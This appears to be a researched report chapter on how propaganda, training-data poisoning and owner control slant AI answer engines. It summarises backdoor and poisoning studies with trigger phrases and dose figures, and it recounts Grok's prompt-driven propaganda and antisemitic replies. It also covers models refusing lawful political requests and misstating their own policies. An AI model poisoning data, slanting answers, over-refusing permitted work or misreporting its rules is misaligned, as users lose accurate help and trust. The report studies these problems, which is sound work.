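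Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, did this with short comments of the kind that readers leave under articles. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. They then put their own text in place of the comments in stored copies, without touching the live sites. The software that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed a check for English, and 47.1% of those scored well enough for quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

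0.034 × 0.719 × (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471) ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Only a small share of pages have a comment section, and a comment posted on one of those has about a 4% chance of getting into the training data. A propagandist who wanted to get 250 comments in would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages and post roughly 6,300 comments. A program could post that many, although spam filters would stop some. The true chance is probably lower than 4%, because every page in the sample was already in the archive, and a propagandist can't be sure that the crawler will return after the comment appears.

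These filters remove pages that look like junk, so they can miss false claims written in good English. Some developers also have a language model rewrite pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated commands but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Rewriting may therefore protect less against propaganda than against cruder attacks.

### Real propaganda in the archive

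DFRLab searched Common Crawl for existing propaganda. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The Pravda network's English site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes the pages easy to copy. Even so, 40,000 pages is a tiny part of the archive. The network's site for the United States publishes that many in 23 days, at the rate the American Sunlight Project measured.

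DFRLab couldn't test whether models had learned from these pages. It needed a large base model, one that has not been trained to follow instructions and only continues the text it receives. Few such models are public. DFRLab chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, but its training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed.

DFRLab therefore tested the model on older propaganda. It gave the model the opening of a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The same test produced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site that was part of the Russian Doppelgänger campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

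Meta's filters may have removed Reliable Russian News, as DFRLab suggests. However, models mostly memorise text that is repeated in their training data, so 17 copies of one article could leave a clearer trace than 10,000 different pages that each appear once. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, or detect a claim that the model learned without memorising the wording.

Luck also seems to affect whether propaganda gets into the training data. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names, built websites that load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's software doesn't run such code, so the Glassbridge pages that DFRLab checked in the archive contained no article text. Press releases on the same sites loaded normally, and the model could reproduce one from a Chinese state broadcaster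 almost exactly. The firms presumably chose the design to look modern and kept most of their propaganda out of the archive by accident, but a web developer could quickly change the sites so that the archive captures the articles.

### What the 250 documents did

DFRLab supports its warning with *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. DFRLab cites it as showing that 250 malicious documents can compromise even very large models' answers. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models on ordinary text mixed with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, each of which began normally, then contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase when the training text included 250 of these documents, but none did so reliably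 with 100.

The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016% of its training text. This supports DFRLab's general concern, because propagandists may not need to increase their output as fast as training sets grow.

Making a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase is very different from changing what it says about Ukraine, though. The phrase was rare, so almost nothing else in the training data taught the model how to continue after it. A false claim about the war has to outweigh a huge amount of other writing. The planted documents also had no noticeable effect on responses to prompts without the phrase, whereas a propagandist wants to influence people who ask ordinary questions.

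The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), about a thirtieth as many as the model in DFRLab's own audit, though DFRLab describes the study's models as very large. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect of a similar trigger. Anthropic adds in its summary that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 propaganda articles can change a model's account of a political dispute.

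### How much text changes an opinion

In an experiment closer to propaganda, Graf and colleagues trained small models on web text containing short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without these passages did so 52% to 55% of the time.

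The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added. The token counts are the planted share multiplied by the total training text, which was about 40 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Planted share of training text | Planted tokens | Increase in the base model | Increase after instruction training |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
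| 65 million | 0.1% | 2,600,000 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2,800,000 | 17.6 | 2.7 |

The first two models were trained on about the same amount of planted text and shifted by similar amounts, although the planted share was ten times smaller for the larger model. The last two rows show the same pattern. As with the trigger phrase, the amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share. About 280,000 planted tokens, fewer than the 250 documents contained, shifted the larger base model by 11 points.

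Most of that shift disappeared when the researchers trained the models on examples of helpful and safe answers, as providers do before release. The larger model lost more of it than the smaller one. When the planted text was written as plain prose instead of a labelled dialogue, almost none of the shift remained in the largest models, even at the highest dose. A campaign like this could therefore affect a base model that a developer downloads but barely change the finished chatbot.

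Established facts seem to be harder to change. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) further trained existing models on true and false answers to questions such as which animal runs fastest. When 10% of the statements were false, the models came to prefer the false answer for only 5–9% of questions. This rose to 27–33% when half the statements were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. This suggests that the balance between true and false text matters, but the number of false statements rose along with their share, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

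If the balance of true and false text does matter, a propagandist would struggle to change what a model has learned about a famous battle but might succeed with an invented pilot, because no true text about him exists. Data voids would then be a weakness in training data as well as in search. They may be less useful to the propagandist in training data, because a model usually learns about a new story months later, when the data may also include fact-checks.

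### Why removal is difficult

DFRLab writes that the only remedy for harmful training data is to retrain the whole model at great expense. Graf and colleagues found that routine later training removed most of the effect of small amounts of planted text, which suggests that DFRLab's view is too pessimistic in such cases. But a model can still be affected after it appears to have recovered.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model on text that gave false capitals for several countries, then trained it again on the true ones. Afterwards it preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. The researchers also asked it yes-or-no questions about whether a capital was in certain groups of cities, and used a fixed rule to pick one of eight cities from its answers. The pick was right only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. For a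 model that had received the same correction but had never learned the false capitals, the pick was right 88.4% of the time.

This is an extreme case because the false statements had completely replaced the true ones, and the researchers tested only one model. When they added false statements alongside the true ones, which is closer to what happens on the web, the corrected model still got 82.7%. But the experiment shows that a developer can't confirm a repair by asking only about the fact that was wrong.

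Searching a model's answers for the exact false claim can also miss that claim's influence. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on these posts and asked them for accounts of the fires. Of 36 answers, 15 mentioned arson arrests, compared with one after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

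Providers replace their models regularly, but a new model can learn the same falsehood from the same archive unless the developer removes the text first. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and other EU-sanctioned sites from its training data. They believed they were the first to do this.

### When a state controls the news

A government that controls its country's media can influence models without planting anything in their training data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) argues that this is already happening. It reports six studies, the first five on China.

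The first study searched CulturaX, an open training dataset derived mainly from Common Crawl, for passages copied from about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Of the dataset's 189 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared substantial wording with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of them in the dataset.

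Waight and colleagues note that this is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it counts passages of state text copied anywhere but only Wikipedia's own pages. When they looked for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to one, which is still large.

Companies don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of state text in commercial models. The researchers chose 20-word phrases typical of state articles and gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the first ten words of each. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases nearly exactly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web text. Their training data therefore probably included the state's wording, though not necessarily from the state's own sites. Memorising a phrase doesn't prove that the phrase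 changes the views a model expresses.

The third study provides the direct evidence of cause because it is the only one that changed a model's training and measured the effect. The researchers further trained copies of Llama 2, an open model originally trained on little Chinese text, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary web pages. They then trained each copy to follow instructions in English. When asked in Chinese, the copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer about China than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other texts had weaker effects. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democracy.

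This slant remained after instruction training, unlike most of the slant in Graf and colleagues' models. One reason may be that Llama 2 was trained on the state articles last, and recent text tends to affect a model more. Its training data also included little other Chinese text to offset them. A commercial model is trained on far more Chinese text, with state articles mixed in, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

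If state text influences commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to China's government when the question is in Chinese, because a model draws more heavily on text in the language of the question. In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered the same questions in Chinese and English, and nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, but found no clear difference on questions about other subjects. When a language model was the judge, the figures were 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

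These two experiments show that the language of the question changes the answer, but they can't show that state media are the reason. People who write in Chinese may simply be more favourable to China on average, and censorship silences many of those who aren't. Because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models share the slant, someone who checks one against the other in Chinese may get the same slant from both.

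The sixth study covered 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The less free a country's press, the more models favoured its government in the national language over English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many other ways. But the pattern didn't appear for questions about the United States or China, which rules out the simple explanation that models are more positive about everything in those languages.

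These studies used models that are now old, but the researchers have repeated the second, fourth and sixth with current models. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Every current model they tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese, and newer models completed far more of the state's phrases. The pattern has persisted through two years of improvements in AI, but these results don't establish its cause any better than the earlier ones did.

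### Planting text and controlling a language

The Pravda network publishes propaganda in languages that many independent publishers also use. It can publish quickly and choose its claims, but it has to compete with those publishers, and developers can block its sites. A government that controls most of the news in a language has much less competition. Its wording spreads through newspapers, reposts and ordinary web pages, while its censors remove criticism that a model could otherwise learn from. Waight and colleagues believe this influence on models has so far been unintentional, but governments can now see that it works, which gives them a reason to do it deliberately.

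A planted story gives a model a specific falsehood that a fact-checker can test, while years of controlled news are more likely to make a model's general tone more favorable to the government, often without any single false statement. Many of the people affected already see the same message in their own media, so it may not change their minds much. However, someone who turns to a foreign engine for an outside view may unknowingly get a milder version of the official one. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger".

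*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used FineWeb, another open collection based on Common Crawl, to measure how much of the training data in each language comes from state media. Its definition of state media includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, but the third column below counts only outlets whose editorial line a government controls.

| Language | All state media, share of pages | Controlled outlets, share of pages |
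|---|---:|---:|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |

Li and colleagues found that state media made up only 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese ones. The Chinese figure is much lower than Waight and colleagues' 1.64%, partly because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites and missed copies elsewhere. Their other figures probably understate the spread of state text for the same reason.

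State media also made up a tiny share of English pages, 0.19% in 2025, but the proportion of those state-media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of this rise depends on how Li and colleagues classify outlets. They applied the 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count American government broadcasters, such as Voice of America, as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share still rose from 33% to 82%.

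The sharpest increase began in late 2024, mainly because many independent outlets had blocked AI crawlers and disappeared from the data, while most state-controlled outlets stayed open. News companies have good reasons not to give their work away, but each one that refuses raises the proportion of state propaganda in models' training data. Governments can keep their articles free because they want influence more than subscribers.

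Developers could also exclude state-controlled outlets, but they already have little training text in the languages where this matters most. In Uyghur, doing so would remove about a tenth of their pages, and copies of the same articles would remain on other sites.

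## What owners and governments can change from inside

A developer that keeps propaganda out of its training data can still slant its engine's answers, by choice or because a government demands it.

### The means an owner has

| What the owner changes | How soon it takes effect | Whom it reaches | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Within hours | Everyone who uses that product | The wording, if the company publishes it |
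| Further training | Days to months | Everyone who uses the model, including through other companies' products | Only that answers differ |
| Blocked or favoured sources | Within hours | People whose questions involve those sources | The sources cited, but not those left out |
| Paid placement | Once the owner sells it | People who ask about that kind of product | A label, if the advertisement is separate from the answer |
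| Use of the owner's own sites | Within hours | People whose questions those sites cover | The citations, but not the reason for them |

The owner of an answer engine can change its answers quickly. When a user asked xAI's Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it replied "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk, who controls xAI, promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to "low fertility rates", one of his favourite causes (WUSF, 2025).

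Outsiders can inspect some system prompts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Anthropic and xAI published theirs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta did not. Even Anthropic's published version omitted the tool descriptions, which can include instructions on how to search the web.

Further training and rules about sources are harder to see. In February 2025, Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, but Grok's answers on the subject stayed softer than before, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The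 Decoder suspected further training or some other hidden control. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" to a call for more openness about such controls.

A model can also favour its owner without being instructed to. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a controversial question. They could see this only because Grok displayed its searches. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt by asking which side Grok supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. He quotes xAI's explanation that the model had no opinion of its own, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then adjusted the prompt.

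An owner's sites can influence a rival's engine too. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, nine times in answering just over a dozen questions. So someone who avoids Grok because of Musk may still read material from a site he controls.

Google's AI summaries often cite YouTube, which Google owns. The SEO software company SE Ranking studied more than 50,000 health searches in Germany and found that YouTube was the most-cited site, with about 4% of citations. Hospitals and doctors publish videos there, so YouTube's size could explain the result without favouritism. To show favouritism, a researcher would need to find Google choosing YouTube over equally relevant videos elsewhere.

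Paid placement is easier to judge when a company announces it. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It labels them, puts them below the answer and says they don't influence what ChatGPT writes. An owner could make more money by selling a place in the answer itself. GEO firms have to get a client's page retrieved and hope it changes the recommendation, but the owner could guarantee both, and the result would look like any other recommendation. There is no good evidence that OpenAI does this, but outsiders can't easily check its promise.

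### Grok in May and July 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. The new prompt required "a specific response on a political topic", according to the company statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Users who asked about a baseball player's statistics or a picture of a dog got passages about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. When they complained, Grok often apologised and then returned to the subject. Some of its replies said that its creators had instructed it to do this.

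Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the replies the same day, and other news organisations soon reproduced them. They could do this quickly because Grok, unlike most chatbots, answers publicly on X. SpaceDaily reported that many of the replies later disappeared.

xAI called the change "unauthorized" and restored the earlier prompt. It admitted that someone had got around its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock. On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder thinks this may have been a side effect, because the temporary prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". By 21 May, Grok was using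 mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

The July incident began with an update to Grok that Musk announced on 4 July, saying xAI had improved it "significantly". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the company added instructions that weekend to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. Users noticed a shift to the right. One answer called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, Fortune (2025) reported.

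At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated the code that feeds instructions to Grok. Over the next 16 hours, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", named Hitler as the person best suited to deal with Jewish people, and repeated antisemitic stereotypes. The posts spread widely on X. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission. On 8 July, xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction and suspended Grok's text replies.

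xAI apologised later that week. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces its explanation, which is that the update had accidentally restored some old instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok had therefore echoed extremist users. xAI said it had removed the old instructions and rebuilt the system, and it published a new prompt.

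NPR had linked the posts to the instruction from the weekend, but xAI removed both sets of instructions, so outsiders couldn't test which one was responsible. The published prompts didn't help either. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about offending people was missing from the published prompt history. xAI updated that history by hand, so the published prompt could differ from the one in use.

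### What a subtler change would look like

The New York Times measured a less conspicuous change in Grok over the same period. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC under the different system prompts that xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right*. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, the May version declined to answer without "neutral statistics". In July, after Musk had complained about an earlier answer, Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. According to NPR, right-wing violence has been more frequent and deadly.

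FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. A short instruction evidently gives imprecise control, since it also moved some answers in a direction Musk presumably didn't want. But a version of Grok for businesses that ran without these instructions gave more neutral answers, much like ChatGPT's and Gemini's, which is good evidence that the prompt caused the overall slant. The reporters could make the comparison only because they had the old prompts.

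Without the prompts, an outsider has to compare answers from before and after a suspected change. Suppose that an owner wants to favour one party's tax plan. Half of the engine's answers favoured that plan before the change, and 60% do afterwards. These figures are invented. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly this many answers from each period:

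n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share before the change and p₂ is the share after it. If the owner raises the share from 50% to 60%, n, the number of answers the researcher needs from each period, is about 385. If the owner raises it only to 55%, n is about 1,560. The researcher must also have collected the first set of answers before the change.

If a million people ask about the tax plan, raising the share of favourable answers from 50% to 60% gives 100,000 more people a favourable answer. None of them has any reason to be suspicious, because the answer is on topic and many people were already getting the same one before the change. In May, a single Grok reply about South Africa to a question about baseball was enough to show that something was wrong. A similar instruction telling Grok to call the matter disputed, but only in answers to questions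 about South African farming, could have lasted for months.

Finding the difference also doesn't show what caused it. The owner may have changed the engine deliberately, but a routine model update or new articles on the web could have the same effect.

### What Chinese models leave out

In China, the law requires companies to make such changes. The government's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, are officially meant to promote the healthy development of the technology while protecting national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. AI output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion, harm the nation's image or undermine national unity and social stability. Before launch, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator.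 In 2024, 238 services completed this registration. The regulator audits models' answers to political questions and can fine or close companies that don't comply.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested models with 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that the government had censored on social media, and asked each model every question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused 0% to 2.8% of the time.

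When a model refuses to answer, users at least know that something is missing, but some inaccurate answers gave them no such sign. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That could be an ordinary error by a model trained on little text about him, but whatever the cause, it misleads readers who don't know who he was.

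Pan and Xu give two reasons to doubt that the refusals come only from training data from the censored Chinese web, without any intervention by the companies. If they did, the language of the question should matter most, but refusal rates differed much more between Chinese and foreign models than between questions in Chinese and in English. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 topics that people in China can discuss openly, which suggests that they aren't simply less capable or more cautious. ChatGLM, the least restrictive Chinese model, was the only one released before the rules took effect, but it also came out of a university, which could also explain the difference. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals.

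In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. They asked models to help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as writing a statement or organising a petition. They changed only the place, setting each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

| | Set in China | Set abroad | Set in an invented place |
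|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi produced a practical plan for a petition in Canada, but directed the user to official channels when the same petition was in China. General caution can't explain the difference, because the activity was identical.

The pattern also resembles the Chinese state's own censorship. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could lead people to act together. The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of a government, but only 41.7% of requests just to express opposition. The second figure is still higher than the earlier research would predict, since criticism alone poses little risk of collective action. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify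 the requests, three of the four could nearly always tell criticism from organising, so those three weren't refusing criticism because they mistook it for a call to protest.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. An auditor who counted only refusals would underestimate the restriction. The experiment tested requests for help with political activities, so its percentages don't show how often a Chinese answer engine withholds facts.

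Some evidence points to deliberate rules. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes asking DeepSeek twice why China had imprisoned the journalist Zhang Zhan. The two replies were almost identical, praised China's "independent judiciary" and never named her. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, DeepSeek's visible reasoning about Xi Jinping repeatedly mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics", although its final answers didn't. In the same study, DeepSeek rated French president Emmanuel Macron above Xi, so the control was far from complete.

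Some Russian models behave the same way as Chinese ones. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT refused to answer questions about political figures at very high rates when asked in Russian.

### Foreign restrictions in American models

The American models refused 22.9% of requests set in China, which is surprising because no Chinese regulator approves their answers. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board, found a similar pattern in more countries. The board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten models, nine American and one from DeepSeek, for flyers and poems criticising governments. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries that restrict political speech, such as Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and 14% of requests about five freer ones. The board sent the requests from Australia, where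 none of the restrictive laws apply.

Refusals varied widely around the average. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi but fulfilled all five for a flyer against Trump. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned laws against insulting the monarch in most of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia.

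These results don't show that any government put pressure on an American company. The same pattern could arise by accident if a developer trains its model to keep users out of legal trouble, or if the training data is full of warnings about those laws. Whatever the cause, people in Australia lose help with criticism that is legal where they live.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The United States has used its power as a customer. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, summarized in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements on Contractors*. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in its output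 unless the user asks for them. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model’s political bias* reported that the stated aim was reliable output "free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas".

That December, the White House budget office's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into contract terms. Agencies must include the principles in new purchases of language models, and sellers must provide enough information for agencies to judge whether they comply. Agencies also had to review existing contracts and update their internal rules by 11 March 2026, according to Government Executive (2025). The Department of Energy (2026) sent its purchasing staff its own instructions in May 2026.

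The Chinese rules determine which AI services the public may use. The American order covers only what the government buys, so a company can still sell other customers a model that breaks both principles. But it may not want to pay to maintain two versions, in which case the government's terms would affect all its customers. The order's effect also depends on who defines neutrality, and the government takes a side in a political dispute by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. It is unknown how much the order has changed commercial models' answers.

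In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy that would cover AI products for the public. The FTC (2026) reasons that consumers expect AI systems to be objective and accurate, so a company that distorts the output for undisclosed ideological ends may be deceiving them. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a company could avoid trouble by clearly and repeatedly disclosing that its system prioritizes certain objectives. In principle, the policy would apply to Musk's changes to Grok as much as to a slant that the Trump administration dislikes.

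Critics doubt that the FTC would apply its proposed AI policy evenly. Free Press' *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026) calls the proposal an unconstitutional attempt to police speech. The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* says the policy targets politically motivated steering, and quotes one of the commission's examples, in which a company secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". A rule against secretly slanting answers could protect users from owners, but it would also give the government a reason to investigate companies whose answers it considers ideological.

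### Why an owner might hold back

Owners also have commercial reasons not to abuse their control. People can switch engines, and businesses are unlikely to pay for one that might insult their customers. xAI seems to have recognised this when it sold businesses a version of Grok without Musk's editorial instructions. But it kept those instructions for users on X, some of whom called for "MechaHitler" to return after the repair. Competition therefore rewards neutrality only where customers want it, and a partisan engine can be profitable, as a partisan newspaper can.

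Rivals and reporters catch obvious changes. Journalists exposed the May incident within a day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly mocked xAI for it. Rivals have much less evidence to cite when the change is a few percentage points in one direction. They are no help if a government makes the same demand of every company, as China's does.

Published rules give critics a standard to apply. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, says the models should not steer users towards an agenda of their own. An auditor can compare ChatGPT's answers with that rule and ask OpenAI to explain any difference. But such a document describes only what a company intends, and xAI described Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" while it was making the changes that the New York Times measured. To tell whether OpenAI ordered a slant in ChatGPT, an auditor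 would also need to see the system prompt, the training and the rules for choosing sources.

Asking an engine about its policies is not a reliable way to learn them. In the Oversight Board's tests, some models refused to criticise Xi or the Saudi crown prince and cited a general policy against criticising named world leaders. The same models then wrote flyers against Trump and King Charles, and the board found no sign that the policy existed.

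## Whether readers check what they are told

An engine's account of its own policies may be unreliable, but readers can open its sources, search elsewhere or question the answer. If they do, a false answer does less harm, whether a marketer, a government or the engine's owner caused it.

### How often people click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses web browsing data from March 2025 for 900 American adults who had agreed to let Pew track them. They made 68,879 different Google searches that month, which Pew reran in April to see which ones produced an AI summary. The table shows what people did immediately after visiting a results page.

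| | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the AI summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Pew recorded only the first three sources in each summary, so the true share of source clicks may be slightly above 1%. It also counted a session as over if someone left the browser for five seconds, though they may have only switched to another app.

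People may need fewer links for the kinds of search that produce a summary. To allow for this, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed Pew's 2025 data, adjusting for the length and phrasing of each search and for each person's habits. People were still less likely to click a link when there was a summary. For a short keyword search, the odds of a click were about half as high. Summaries were also associated with ending the session, but this association varied more with phrasing. With a summary, the odds of stopping were roughly 60% higher after a keyword search, but only about 20% higher after a question.

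Pew only observed people, so it couldn't show that the summaries caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment in which 1,065 desktop users installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid Google's AI summaries. On searches that would have produced a summary, this group clicked an average of 0.61 ordinary results, compared with 0.38 for people who saw the summaries. The summaries therefore reduced clicks by 38%, or by 39.8% in a June revision, according to PPC Land. People without summaries were just as satisfied with their searches.

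Searchers who don't click on a result haven't necessarily skipped a check. Most of Pew's searches without a summary also led to no click on a result, and someone looking up a film's running time has little to verify. In the experiment, summaries removed about 23 clicks per 100 searches, and many of those clicks would have been to find an answer rather than to check one. But a searcher who opens a page to find an answer also sees who published it, so the summaries may have removed some checks that people used to make unintentionally.

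### What a click reveals

Readers who do click may find that the source doesn't contain what they read in the summary. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days from a crawler at Washington University in St. Louis and collected 7,583 AI summaries. They split the summaries into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the text of all the pages its summary cited. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, at least one page contradicted another 2.7%, and the pages conflicted with one another on a further 1.4%. One summary described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although according to its source the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

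Human reviewers checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98, but the 11.0% figure is probably too high. The researchers couldn't read the social media posts and videos that many summaries cited. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers read them. An unsupported claim may still be true, since the model that wrote the summary could have learned it in training.

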